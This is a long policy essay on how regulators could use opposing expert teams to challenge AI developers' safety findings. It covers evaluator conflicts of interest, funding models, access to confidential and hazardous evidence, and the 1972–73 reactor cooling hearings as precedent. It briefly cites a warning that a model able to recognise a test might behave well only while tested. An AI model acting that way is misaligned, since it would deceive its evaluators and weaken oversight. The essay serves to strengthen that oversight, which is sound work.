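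Most of these criticisms seem right. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the correct answer to the checklist's employment question was "No", even though a team member had been discussing a job with the company. Readers learned about the offer because METR chose to disclose it separately. The gaps are easy to close. A regulator could require candidates to declare four years of employment and consulting, any current job discussions, and their main donors' known holdings in AI companies. It should exclude anyone negotiating a job with the developer. Excluding everyone who worked for a developer in the past four years would rule out too many skilled testers, so one year is a better cutoff for a seat on the opposing team.

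### Bias, appearance and power

Critics often put all these ties together as evidence that evaluators are not independent, but they call for different remedies.

Job prospects, shares and the wish to be invited back are the ties most likely to change what an evaluator writes, because they give the evaluator a personal reason to soften a conclusion. FDA advisers who sat on advisory boards only for the company whose drug was under review were much more likely to vote for it. There is no comparable study of AI evaluators. METR's November reports on Anthropic suggest that METR is not captive, but outsiders cannot see the criticisms an evaluator decided not to make. A regulator could get better evidence by giving the same file to several evaluators with different ties and comparing their reports.

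The Christiano marriage and the RAND grant are mainly problems of appearance. Either could bias someone, but the board appointment came after the investigation, and Coefficient Giving was one step removed from METR's grant. Appearance still matters, because a review that the public distrusts will settle little. The test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole field, asking how people would react if evaluators of Shell and BP had similar connections to the oil industry. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts publicly, which would cheaply answer some of the doubts.

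Curi reported that critics also attack evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Links to AI companies would tend to make an evaluator lenient, and a prior belief that AI is very dangerous would tend to make one harsh. The same person could have both biases, which work in opposite directions. Prior worry about AI is almost a qualification for joining an opposing team, since people argue better when they sincerely hold the doubts they are assigned to raise. The danger is filling the whole team with people from one movement, as the board did with Soviet hawks in 1976. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of AI companies are well placed to judge models. A regulator can still widen the pool with people from universities,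 cybersecurity firms and defence laboratories.

The objections about power would remain even if every evaluator were free of conflicts of interest. Gyges's complaint about METR's size is one of them, since about 35 employees could hardly keep track of a company with thousands. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on that question and could not make Anthropic complete the check.

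OpenAI's programme shows the same weakness. Its chief executive had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the arrangement announced in November was narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo Research, one of the four, is contacted by an employee who is not on an approved list, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

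The LessWrong essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes the more basic objection that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody proves a system dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it safe. A reader replied that existing evaluators make binding law easier to pass, because legislators only have to make the evaluations compulsory. Both points have merit. Skilled evaluators are useful to a regulator under either burden of proof, but their existence doesn't settle which burden the law should impose. Disclosure rules can't settle that either, and they can't give an evaluator the right to finish a check that a developer wants to drop.

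### Who pays and who appoints

Paying counter-experts and choosing them are separate decisions. A regulator could make the developer pay for a review without letting it pick the reviewers.

| Arrangement | Effect on supply | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | Grows quickly, because developers can pay market rates | Weak, because the evaluator wants the next contract |
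| All developers pay a levy and the regulator spends it | Grows steadily if the levy lasts for years | Stronger, because no single developer controls anyone's pay |
| Government employs the experts | Grows slowly, but builds lasting skill | Free of developers, but exposed to ministers |
| Philanthropists give grants | Has paid for much of the present field | No fee from the developer, but donors may have shares or strong views |
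| The regulator draws names at random from an approved list | Adds nobody, and needs a long list | Takes away the developer's choice |
| The regulator funds intervenors | Brings in people who could not otherwise afford to take part | Free of developers, but the regulator picks who gets money |

Apollo Research follows the first arrangement. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges developers a market rate. It refuses outcome-dependent fees and any grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it recuses staff with a financial interest. These are sensible protections against bribes and personal windfalls, but they don't remove the organisation's interest in being hired again.

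Random assignment addresses that interest. If one of six approved teams would let a doubtful finding pass, a developer that knows the teams will choose that one every time, while a random draw will choose it one time in six. A team also gains no extra work by softening its report, because the draw ignores past results. But if the list has only two biology teams and one is lenient, that team will get half the biology work. The regulator can partly avoid this by drawing individuals instead of organisations and forming a new team for each review.

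A levy would provide the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* models its proposal on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies and argues for creating trusted outside assessors before a disaster makes them necessary. A guaranteed income would help small organisations to hire, but paying for assessments does not ensure that they examine anything important. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* notes that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The regulator, not the assessors or the developers, should therefore decide which findings the levy pays to contest.

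Hiring experts as government staff is the best protection against dependence on developers, and it keeps their experience within the state. But these staff may be less willing to contradict a minister who wants a model released, and governments rarely match AI companies' salaries. Philanthropic grants can support experts whom no government or company wants to hear from, but a donor can change priorities at any time, and a few donors fund many of the same organisations.

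An intervenor is an outside group that a regulator admits as a party to its hearing. Funding intervenors is the arrangement most likely to bring in sceptics from outside the evaluators' circle, such as academic virologists or labour groups worried about automated research. Few of them could afford to test a frontier model without help. The regulator should pay for specified work, such as fifty attempts at a task, and require the group to submit all the results. Otherwise the money may go to arguments that no test could settle.

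Curi also reported Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Competitors have skilled staff and a strong motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to delay a competing product or learn its secrets, so it would be better to have them propose tests than run them.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has already appointed outside experts under its AI Act. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) announced a panel of 60 scientists and engineers, serving two-year terms, to advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The panel concentrates on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT.

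Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the regulation that sets the panel's rules, members serve in a personal capacity. During their terms they may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might compromise that independence. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that these declarations are public, that members may not take instructions from anyone, and that the AI Office must actively manage conflicts of interest.

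The ban is stricter than AEF-1's employment question, because it covers contracts as well as jobs and applies to every AI provider. It applies only during a member's term, so only the declaration would reveal a recent job or a pending offer. The panel also shows how small the field is. According to the University of Cambridge, one member is its professor José Hernández-Orallo, who also signed the evaluators' letter in September. Signing was not a conflict of interest, but at least one adviser on enforcing the law has also campaigned over how evaluators should work.

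The panel's sixty experts are unlikely to solve the shortage, because most of them presumably have other jobs. If each gave two weeks a year, the panel would supply 120 person-weeks, or the equivalent of three full-time people. It would be more useful for supplying judges, or candidates for an opposing team, than for testing models. Recruitment was also slow. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and announced the members almost a year later. A developer releasing a model every two or three months would have released at least four in that time.

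A regulator starting now should therefore recruit a standing list of counter-experts before it has a finding to review. It could pay them from a levy, draw each team at random from those with the right expertise and no disqualifying conflict of interest, and set aside some of the levy for intervenors. Contracts should last several years and continue regardless of what a team concludes. They should also pay for regular practice on current models, with access guaranteed by law, because a counter-expert who first uses a model when the review begins is likely to get less out of it than the developer did.

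## Giving opposing experts confidential and hazardous evidence

Even counter-experts who know a model well can't properly challenge a finding without the developer's records of how it tested that model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence, but the right way to control that evidence depends on the reason.

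| Reason for secrecy | Typical material | Who should not see it | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Training methods, computing budgets, figures on research speed | Competitors | A protective order, limits on later work for competitors, an expiry date |
| Security | Gaps in monitoring, ways around safeguards | Attackers | Background checks, secure storage, publication once the developer has fixed the weakness |
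| Hazard to the public | Model answers that could help someone make a weapon | Anyone who does not need it for the review | A few cleared reviewers, a secure room, no copies |

A cleared reviewer is an expert approved to see classified or hazardous information. That approval does not settle whether the reviewer should see commercial secrets. A former weapons scientist who consults for a rival developer might be a safe reader of hazardous transcripts but a poor choice to review training methods. The reverse might be true of a university virologist with no clearance. Because one document can contain classified, hazardous and commercially secret material, the developer should give a reason for each passage it wants to protect.

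### Protective orders for trade secrets

A protective order is a binding order that lets named people see confidential evidence and limits what they may do with it. In American trade-secret and patent cases, the two companies often draft one together for a judge to approve. A typical order works like this:

1. Each side labels the documents it hands over. Some may go to a few of the opponent's employees, but the more sensitive ones go only to its outside lawyers and independent experts.
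2. The opponent names each expert in advance and lists the expert's recent clients. The owner of the documents then has a week or two to object.
3. The experts sign an undertaking to obey the order, which may bar them from related work for a time.
4. They read the most valuable material, such as source code, on a computer with no network connection, and may print only limited extracts.
5. Either side can challenge a label, and whoever applied it has to justify it.

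Labelling a document confidential takes almost no effort, so companies label too much, and their opponents rarely have time to challenge thousands of labels. Confidential information also leaks despite court orders. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's lawyers failed to black out all the confidential licence terms in an expert's report, and the report then reached Samsung's staff. The court made the law firm pay about $2 million in costs.

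In 2006, David Egilman, an expert witness in litigation over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, gave confidential company documents to a lawyer outside the case who had subpoenaed them, and they reached the New York Times. The documents suggested that Eli Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar, which Lilly denied. A judge found that Egilman had broken the protective order, and he later paid Lilly $100,000 to settle. An opposing team that found evidence of a serious danger in a developer's files could also have to choose between obeying its protective order and disclosing the danger. The order should therefore say that members may take any such evidence to the regulator at once, however it is labelled.

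### Classified evidence in American criminal trials

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 applies when defendants need government secrets to defend themselves. The judge issues a protective order, and defence lawyers usually need security clearance. Before handing over classified documents, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them delete passages or provide a summary instead. The defence must give notice of any secrets it expects to reveal, and the judge decides which are relevant and admissible at a hearing that is usually closed. Prosecutors may then offer a summary instead, or an admission of the facts the secrets would prove. The judge accepts this only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence.

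If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges or rule against the government on the disputed point. In 1989 a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged over the Iran-Contra affair, for this reason. The dismissal left serious charges untried, but without such a penalty the government could keep the secret and still get its conviction.

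The law lets prosecutors argue for deletions to the judge without the defence present. This is a weakness, because a judge who does not know the defence's strategy may not recognise what would help the defence.

Substitution would work well for AI. If Anthropic did not want an opposing team to copy a hazardous transcript, it could instead admit in writing that the model had corrected a specialist's error at a particular stage of the work, without saying what the error was. The transcript could stay in the secure room if the admission let the team make the same argument it would have made with a copy. If Anthropic would neither allow a copy nor make the admission, the judges should treat that part of its finding as unproven.

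### Security secrets in nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets intervenors apply for two kinds of protected information. Safeguards information covers matters such as how a plant protects nuclear material from attack. A less restricted category includes companies' commercial secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interlocutory Review of Rulings on Requests by Potential Parties* (2008), a rule on appeals, describes the procedure then in draft:

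1. The applicant writes to the NRC within a fixed period, explaining which interest the licence could harm and why taking part meaningfully requires the information.
2. An applicant for safeguards information must also show the technical competence to use it and pass a background check, with fingerprints and a credit check. The check can take several months, so people can start it before the NRC announces a hearing.
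3. NRC staff decide whether the applicant is likely to qualify as a party and needs the information.
4. Successful applicants receive the information under a protective order and sign an affidavit of non-disclosure. Unsuccessful ones receive brief reasons and can appeal to a judge, then directly to the commissioners.

The NRC lets a company object to the release of its own commercial secrets, but only the NRC's staff can appeal against a decision to grant access to safeguards information. The NRC feared that companies would otherwise make frivolous claims that opponents were untrustworthy, to discredit them or delay the case. AI developers would be tempted to do the same.

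Experts with security clearance can still be refused access to evidence. Duke Energy wanted to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at its Catawba plant. Diane Curran and Edwin Lyman, the lawyer and expert for a small environmental group called the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, held more than the necessary clearance and had already read Duke's confidential security plan. They also asked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) secret security orders, to compare the plan with the standards the plant had to meet. A licensing board agreed, but the NRC (2004) reversed the decision, ruling that access must be "indispensable" and that wanting context was not enough.

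The commissioners' position had some basis, since neither Duke nor the staff planned to measure the new arrangements against those orders, and every additional reader makes an accidental leak more likely. But Curran and Lyman could not easily show that documents they had never read were indispensable. The commissioners also told licensing boards to defer considerably to the staff, who had opposed this request. For AI, a cleared reviewer should be allowed to read any relevant material in a secure room, and the stricter test of indispensability should apply only to copies that leave the room.

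The standard itself should be public, because an opposing team can't argue that a model fails a test without knowing what the test is. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the US government was using an unpublished framework to decide which frontier models companies could release. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the framework and obtained 132 pages of records, which revealed very little of it.

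### Special advocates

Since 2013, British courts have been able to hear secret evidence in civil cases that affect national security. The government gives the evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who represents the other party's interests. That party and its ordinary lawyers never see it. According to the UK Government's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024), special advocates need permission to consult either of them after reading the evidence. Since 2016, they have been able to ask the government to approve a message without going to court, but officials still check it for security.

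This can leave a special advocate unable to ask the client about a document that the client could explain. A claimant accused of attending a meeting might have been in hospital that day, but the advocate can't ask about that day if the date is secret.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, reviewed the system in the UK Government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He found that it was meeting Parliament's aims, since judges could now consider evidence that the older procedure would have excluded. But it made cases much slower, and special advocates lacked training and support staff. He also noticed that claims for damages tended to settle after the arguments over disclosure had finished but before the government had disclosed anything. By then the government and the special advocate knew how strong the secret evidence was, but the claimant, who had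 to decide whether to settle, did not. Ouseley recommended letting special advocates attend settlement talks, but the government refused.

An AI review could end similarly. A developer that saw that the closed evidence was going against it might offer extra safeguards in return for stopping the review. That could be a good bargain, but the opposing team should still publish what it found.

The government was slow to maintain the system. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those in practice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, said they would accept no new appointments. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reported that their pay scale had not changed since 2001 and that one annual report on the secret procedure had come out more than 18 months late. The government responded to Ouseley the next month and accepted six of his ten proposed changes to court rules. In *Washed-up*,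 McCullough (2024), a veteran special advocate, expressed "profound disappointment". *Secret Justice* (2021) reported that special advocates had also faced objections to discussing the procedure in public, although they and the judges were the only people outside government with first-hand experience of it.

Closed hearings worked better in a recent case. Apple and several campaign groups challenged the Home Secretary's power to issue notices that can require a company to keep its users' data accessible to the intelligence agencies. The Home Secretary argued that even confirming whether Apple had received a notice would damage national security. Newspapers, citing officials, had already reported the notice, and the US director of national intelligence had announced that Britain was dropping it.

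Judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) heard the secrecy dispute in three parts. Everyone attended the open part, Apple but not the campaigners attended the private part, and only the government's side attended the closed part. A barrister appointed by the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. The judges put the substance of their reasoning in a public judgment and kept only additional details for the private and closed ones. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that they openly confirmed Apple had received a notice.

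### What an opposing team needs to see

In an AI review the developer knows its own secrets, so secrecy would exclude outside specialists, intervenors and the public. The opposing team should have access to at least the following.

| Material | Why the team needs it | Where the team sees it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without its safeguards | To learn whether more effort brings out more ability | A secure room for hazardous tasks, a monitored connection for others | The version, budget and number of attempts |
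| Full transcripts | To check the judgements of graders and red-teamers | A secure room if hazardous | Scores, and topics by broad category |
| Failed and abandoned runs | To find out whether the developer reported a fair sample | The team's own secure computers, unless hazardous | A count of all runs, including unreported ones |
| Elicitation records | To see who tried what, and for how long | The team's own secure computers, under a protective order | Hours, budget and general methods |
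| Internal dissent | To find doubts that the developer dismissed | Private interviews, and papers with names removed | The substance of serious objections, without names |

Failed runs can make a score either a worse or a better guide to the model's limits. If the RNA test crashed in several attempts before the eight that Anthropic counted, the model might be more capable than its score indicates. But the score is closer to the model's limits than it looks if the developer tried forty prompts and reported only the best.

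The opposing team should be able to examine earlier versions of the model as well as the final one, along with any evidence that the model recognised the tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. In May, Apollo Research (2026) also warned that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only during the test, and said that evaluators therefore need deeper access.

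Some team members will lack clearance, so the team would face a milder form of the special advocates' problem. The cleared members should collect questions from their colleagues before entering the secure room. Afterwards, they should be able to send further questions through a security officer employed by the regulator, who would remove hazardous details and reply within two working days. The developer should not see these messages, because they would reveal the team's strategy. Many models would be replaced before a months-long background check finished, so the regulator should clear everyone on its standing list in advance.

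Technology can replace some of this trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that used cryptographically secure environments. Such an environment, or enclave, generally runs an evaluator's questions on a company's model inside a sealed system and releases only agreed results. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Carly Tryens describing the enclave as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". An enclave suits a fixed test with an automatic score. It would be less useful to an opposing team that needs to read odd answers and follow them up, because reading them often creates the hazard.

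### The proposal for review at secure hosts

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed a system of confidential review for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list each safety claim and the evidence needed to check it, then choose one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Evidence | What the claim can support |
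|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can rerun the test | A full scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel examines the evidence | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside can examine it | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold |

For controlled claims, the conference would choose a secure host with the right expertise, such as a national AI safety institute or METR, so that authors could not pick a lenient one. A panel of five to seven people would read the evidence there, make no local copies and leave a record of everything it opened. Members would serve three-year terms and stand aside if they had written a paper with an author in the past five years or taken money from the author's organisation in the past two. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how far the evidence supports the claim. Authors could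 dispute the level assigned to a claim at one further panel meeting.

In the paper's invented example, a company says that its model scored below a weapons threshold when tested on 2,400 prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported, but adds that the automatic grader's results differed from people's about 8% of the time, that nobody had tried the model with agent tools, and that nobody had checked whether it recognised the test. A reader learns a lot from these caveats without seeing any of the prompts.

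The restricted level is the best part of the proposal. A developer can keep its evidence entirely to itself, but then it may not rely on that evidence. This penalty affects only developers that need to make the claim the evidence supports, such as a company that wants to publish a NeurIPS paper. It would not affect a company releasing a model under California's present law.

The panel is also too small to replace an opposing team. The paper budgets 40 to 60 hours for each submission, shared among the panel's members. METR spent 28 person-weeks on research speed at Anthropic, which at 40 hours a week is roughly 19 to 28 times as much. A panel with 60 hours can notice that nobody tried agent tools, but it doesn't have time to try them itself.

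Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone is not enough, and asks how to make the results useful now that AI companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. A reviewer might spend a month inside a company and learn only what its staff chose to mention. For access to produce evidence, the review team should settle its tests in advance and record what it asked for, what it received and what it tried. If the developer refused a request, the judges should know before they decide how much weight to give the team's failure to find a problem.

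### Redacting and publishing the results

The developer should not decide alone what the public sees. A regulator could adopt these rules:

1. The developer proposes each redaction and labels it commercial, security or hazard. The opposing team can object, and an official with no role in promoting the AI industry decides, with advice from a specialist on hazardous material.
2. Commercial redactions expire after twelve months unless the developer shows that publication would still harm it. Security redactions last until the developer fixes the weakness, and the regulator checks on progress every six months. Hazard redactions have no automatic expiry, but a specialist reviews them every year.
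3. The judges state publicly whether the hidden material matters to each conclusion, and in which direction. The developer can correct a factual mistake in this statement but can't veto it.
4. The developer can appeal against publication, and the opposing team against a redaction. A cleared judge decides within ten working days, and the passage stays hidden meanwhile.
5. The rest of the report appears on time, whatever happens to the disputed passages.

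METR already says whether Anthropic's redactions affect its conclusions, so the third rule would mostly make a voluntary practice mandatory. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the judges might write, "Hazardous transcripts that we cannot publish make us less confident that the model is below CB-2, but do not change our conclusion." An attacker would learn something from that statement, but not a method, and anyone who reads the company's own reports already knows that the model is somewhere near the threshold.

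It is sensible to keep a passage hidden during an appeal because publication can't be undone. But this would give a developer a reason to appeal over every passage, so any deadline for finishing the review should be extended by the length of the developer's appeals. If the law lets the regulator delay a release, the release should wait too.

Cotra warns that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and closed evidence makes this problem worse. The judges should therefore put all the reasoning they can in the public report, as in the Apple case, and only details in a closed annex. They should also list the annex's contents by category and say which conclusions would stand without it.

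Later opposing teams should be able to read the annexes. Ouseley recommended a secure database of summaries of secret judgments, open to both special advocates and government lawyers. An AI regulator could keep a similar archive, where new counter-experts could learn which elicitation methods had worked on earlier models and which excuses for withholding evidence had turned out to be false.

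## Questioning the evidence in public: the reactor cooling hearings of 1972–1973

The most damaging evidence at the reactor cooling hearings came from memos by the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and from the opinions of scientists at its laboratories. None of it was classified or a trade secret. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so it was defending its own safety rules. Outside groups got much of the evidence onto the public record by demanding documents and then questioning the AEC's witnesses about them.

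*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a detailed account from the mid-1970s, is openly admiring of the outsiders. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history published by the AEC's successor, is more sympathetic to the AEC, though hardly flattering.

### Emergency cooling and the failed tests

A large water-cooled reactor holds about a hundred tons of uranium fuel in thin metal tubes, called cladding. Water flowing between the tubes normally keeps them at about 600°F. If a big pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power, or some 200 megawatts in a large plant. The emergency core cooling system has to cover the fuel with water again within a minute or so. If it fails, the fuel can melt through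 its steel vessel and perhaps through the concrete floor of the containment building. An AEC task force acknowledged in 1967 that the building might not hold in such an accident, so public safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling system.

In late 1970 researchers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho began testing emergency cooling on a small model. They electrically heated a simulated core nine inches long (a real one is twelve feet), let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it left through the same break. Walker and Wellock stress that the model differed from a power reactor in size, design and the path the water took, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But the computer programs used to model such accidents had not predicted the result, and the case for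 real systems relied on such programs.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while a task force prepared a response, and withheld information from its congressional oversight committee. Utilities were pressing for faster licensing. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that required companies to show by calculation that their reactors would stay within certain limits after a pipe broke, including a maximum cladding temperature of 2,300°F. Every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria, although Walker and Wellock note that some would have to lower their peak temperatures, and therefore their power.

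Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had raised another doubt. Fuel tubes swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the new limit, which could narrow the channels the emergency water had to pass through. The AEC cancelled the experiments' funding the same month it issued the criteria.

### From local licences to a national hearing

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), entered the dispute by contesting a local plant's licence. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, noticed that citizens had thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He and several scientists from the group, including the MIT physicist Henry Kendall, filed a petition hours before the deadline. When they raised objections about emergency cooling, the plant's owner replied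 that the plant met the interim criteria, so the petitioners began to attack the criteria.

That November, Ford questioned witnesses at a licensing hearing for Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City. The next month, the licensing board told the AEC that it had serious questions about whether the criteria were technically and legally valid. Other local boards could have reached the same view and held up plants nationwide. The AEC decided to settle the matter in one national hearing, which began in January 1972.

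According to Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974), the parties to the hearings were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups whose technical arm was the Union of Concerned Scientists. The AEC appointed its own employees as the hearing board, and its five commissioners would make the final decision. The AEC first offered a purely advisory hearing, then agreed after negotiations to base its decision on the hearing record. But it refused to let the intervenors subpoena documents or witnesses, which participants in local hearings had always been able to do.

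Without subpoenas, the intervenors obtained evidence in other ways. The AEC, threatened with a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, overruled its own board and released most of the internal documents that the intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, had demanded. Other papers arrived in unmarked envelopes. Ford and Kendall had also visited Oak Ridge in November 1971 and were surprised to find that the scientists there generally shared their misgivings.

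The visit also let them check their own work. Kendall had used the laboratory's data to calculate that about 85% of the fuel rods might swell enough to block 70 to 100% of a cooling channel. Donald Trauger, Oak Ridge's associate director, reported to the AEC that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy. An opposing team in an AI review would benefit from similar access to the people who ran the tests, who can quickly point out when an objection rests on a misunderstanding.

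### What the questions brought out

Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that analysed reactor system performance, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, sent one of the released memos to the task force on June 1, 1971, weeks before the AEC issued the interim criteria. They wrote that "system performance cannot be defined with sufficient assurance" to provide a clear basis for licensing, and they objected to the whole approach, which treated unproven computer programs as definitive. At the hearing, Rosen presented an eighty-page critique and said the AEC was disregarding what was probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to its regulators. Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and wanted reactor power reduced somewhat until better experimental evidence was available.

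Cherry also asked whether any task force member present could not personally support the official testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that lowering one variable in the computer programs by 20% could change their result from an acceptable cooling system to one that might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses testified that a 20% error was within the uncertainty of the measurements. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, still thought the criteria were cautious enough, but he told Cherry that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

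Lauben's objection is a good example of how to question any technical finding. He only had to show that an error of ordinary size would reverse the conclusion, not that the programs were wrong. An opposing team could raise the same objection to an AI developer's finding. If a finding that a model falls below a threshold would change with twice the token budget, or with a modest error in the automatic grader, the judges need to know how sure anyone is about the budget or the grader.

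Oak Ridge's scientists testified next. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist who had worked on the cancelled fuel-tube experiments, had submitted bland written testimony, but he sharply criticised the criteria when questioned. He said that many colleagues shared his concerns and, when asked for evidence, read 28 names into the record. One was William Cottrell, head of Oak Ridge's nuclear safety programme. Cottrell had written to the AEC that he and his co-signers were "not certain" that the criteria gave reasonable assurance of safety. One of his superiors had asked for the letter back, claiming that it was a draft, but Cottrell's later testimony established that it was not.

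Rittenhouse's list of 28 names was striking, but it didn't show how many people understood the subject. If there were only 35, the AEC was ignoring its experts, but 28 out of 300 would be much weaker evidence of that. The list also didn't show how serious each person's doubts were. For an AI finding, the regulator could confidentially survey all the technical staff involved and ask each for the probability that the finding was wrong. The survey should avoid the coarse answers and selective follow-up that METR criticised in Anthropic's staff survey.

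The questions also revealed that AEC managers had been editing the evidence. J. Curtis Haire ran the nuclear safety programme at Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor in charge of the Idaho research. He testified that his laboratory sent its safety reports to the AEC for review before publication, and that it had been forced to cut almost all discussion of what the failed cooling tests implied for emergency cooling systems. Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, ran the office that reviewed the reports. Asked whether his office was censoring them, Shaw said "yes", in the sense he thought Cherry meant the word, and defended the practice as a way of keeping reports factual and free of speculation. Haire replied that the changes were not corrections of technical judgement. He believed Shaw's division wanted to avoid answering public inquiries about safety.

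### Shaw and Kendall as witnesses

Shaw insisted that the criteria were adequate and that no important experimental data were missing. He also said he had prepared his written testimony entirely by himself. Ford then asked about a formula the criteria used to calculate how heat leaves the fuel while the water is escaping. He wanted to know whether it described steady or rapidly changing conditions, which matters because conditions change very fast after a pipe breaks. Shaw could not recall whether he had ever considered the question in those terms, or whether he had read the report the formula came from. When Ford asked what documents he had consulted for his testimony, Shaw could not name any. Asked about the main source of data on refilling the core, he dismissed the question as "detail", although the answer was a test programme he thought he had started himself.

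A trade newsletter, Nucleonics Week, reported that the intervenors had "verbally floored" Shaw. It was fair to ask him what his technical judgements were based on, because he had taken personal responsibility for them and they contradicted his own laboratories. Forgetting some formulas was forgivable in the manager of a huge programme, and it did not make the criteria wrong. The AEC should have called the specialists who knew the answers. An AI developer should likewise have the people who ran its tests testify about them.

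The intervenors testified in August 1972. Ford and Kendall had submitted 300 pages of testimony, and the board ruled that Ford could answer questions only about the parts he had written. An AEC staff member invited a New York Times reporter to watch Kendall's expected defeat. Kendall answered questions for almost two weeks without a serious setback, and argued that reactors might be even less safe than he had written. Westinghouse's lawyer said he would test Kendall's knowledge of 24 technical disciplines, but never got past the second.

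Finally, the lawyer asked whether anybody knew more about any part of emergency cooling than Ford and Kendall did. Kendall readily agreed that many of the AEC's own witnesses knew far more facts. He said the trouble with the experts at Oak Ridge was "that they are not heard", not that they were ignorant. Outsiders could speak freely because the AEC did not control their jobs.

Cross-examination worked well for questions about people and documents, such as who disagreed, who had cut a passage and what a witness had read. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, casting suspicion on the other side can mislead, but here the suspicion was justified, and Cherry and Ford had documents to support many of their questions. The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, yet it could not show whether emergency water would reach a real core. Only a large experiment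 could have shown that. AI tests are usually much quicker than such an experiment, so it makes sense to run the disputed ones first and then question the witnesses about the results.

### The final rule

All the manufacturers except General Electric, which was willing to accept the interim criteria as they stood, argued in their closing statements that the criteria were too strict. Ford and Kendall argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all. The AEC's regulatory staff proposed slightly stricter criteria, and the commissioners essentially adopted them on December 28, 1973.

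| Requirement | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation of the cladding at any point | No figure, but the cladding must not become brittle enough to fail | 17% of its thickness |
| Share of all the cladding that may react with water or steam | 1% | 1% |
| Shape of the core | Still possible to cool | Still possible to cool |

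Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic", while Walker and Wellock call them small but important. Both descriptions are defensible. The lower temperature limit and the new limit on oxidation better protected the cladding from becoming brittle and shattering. But the changes left the intervenors' main complaint unresolved, because companies still had to rely on calculations that nobody had checked against a realistic accident.

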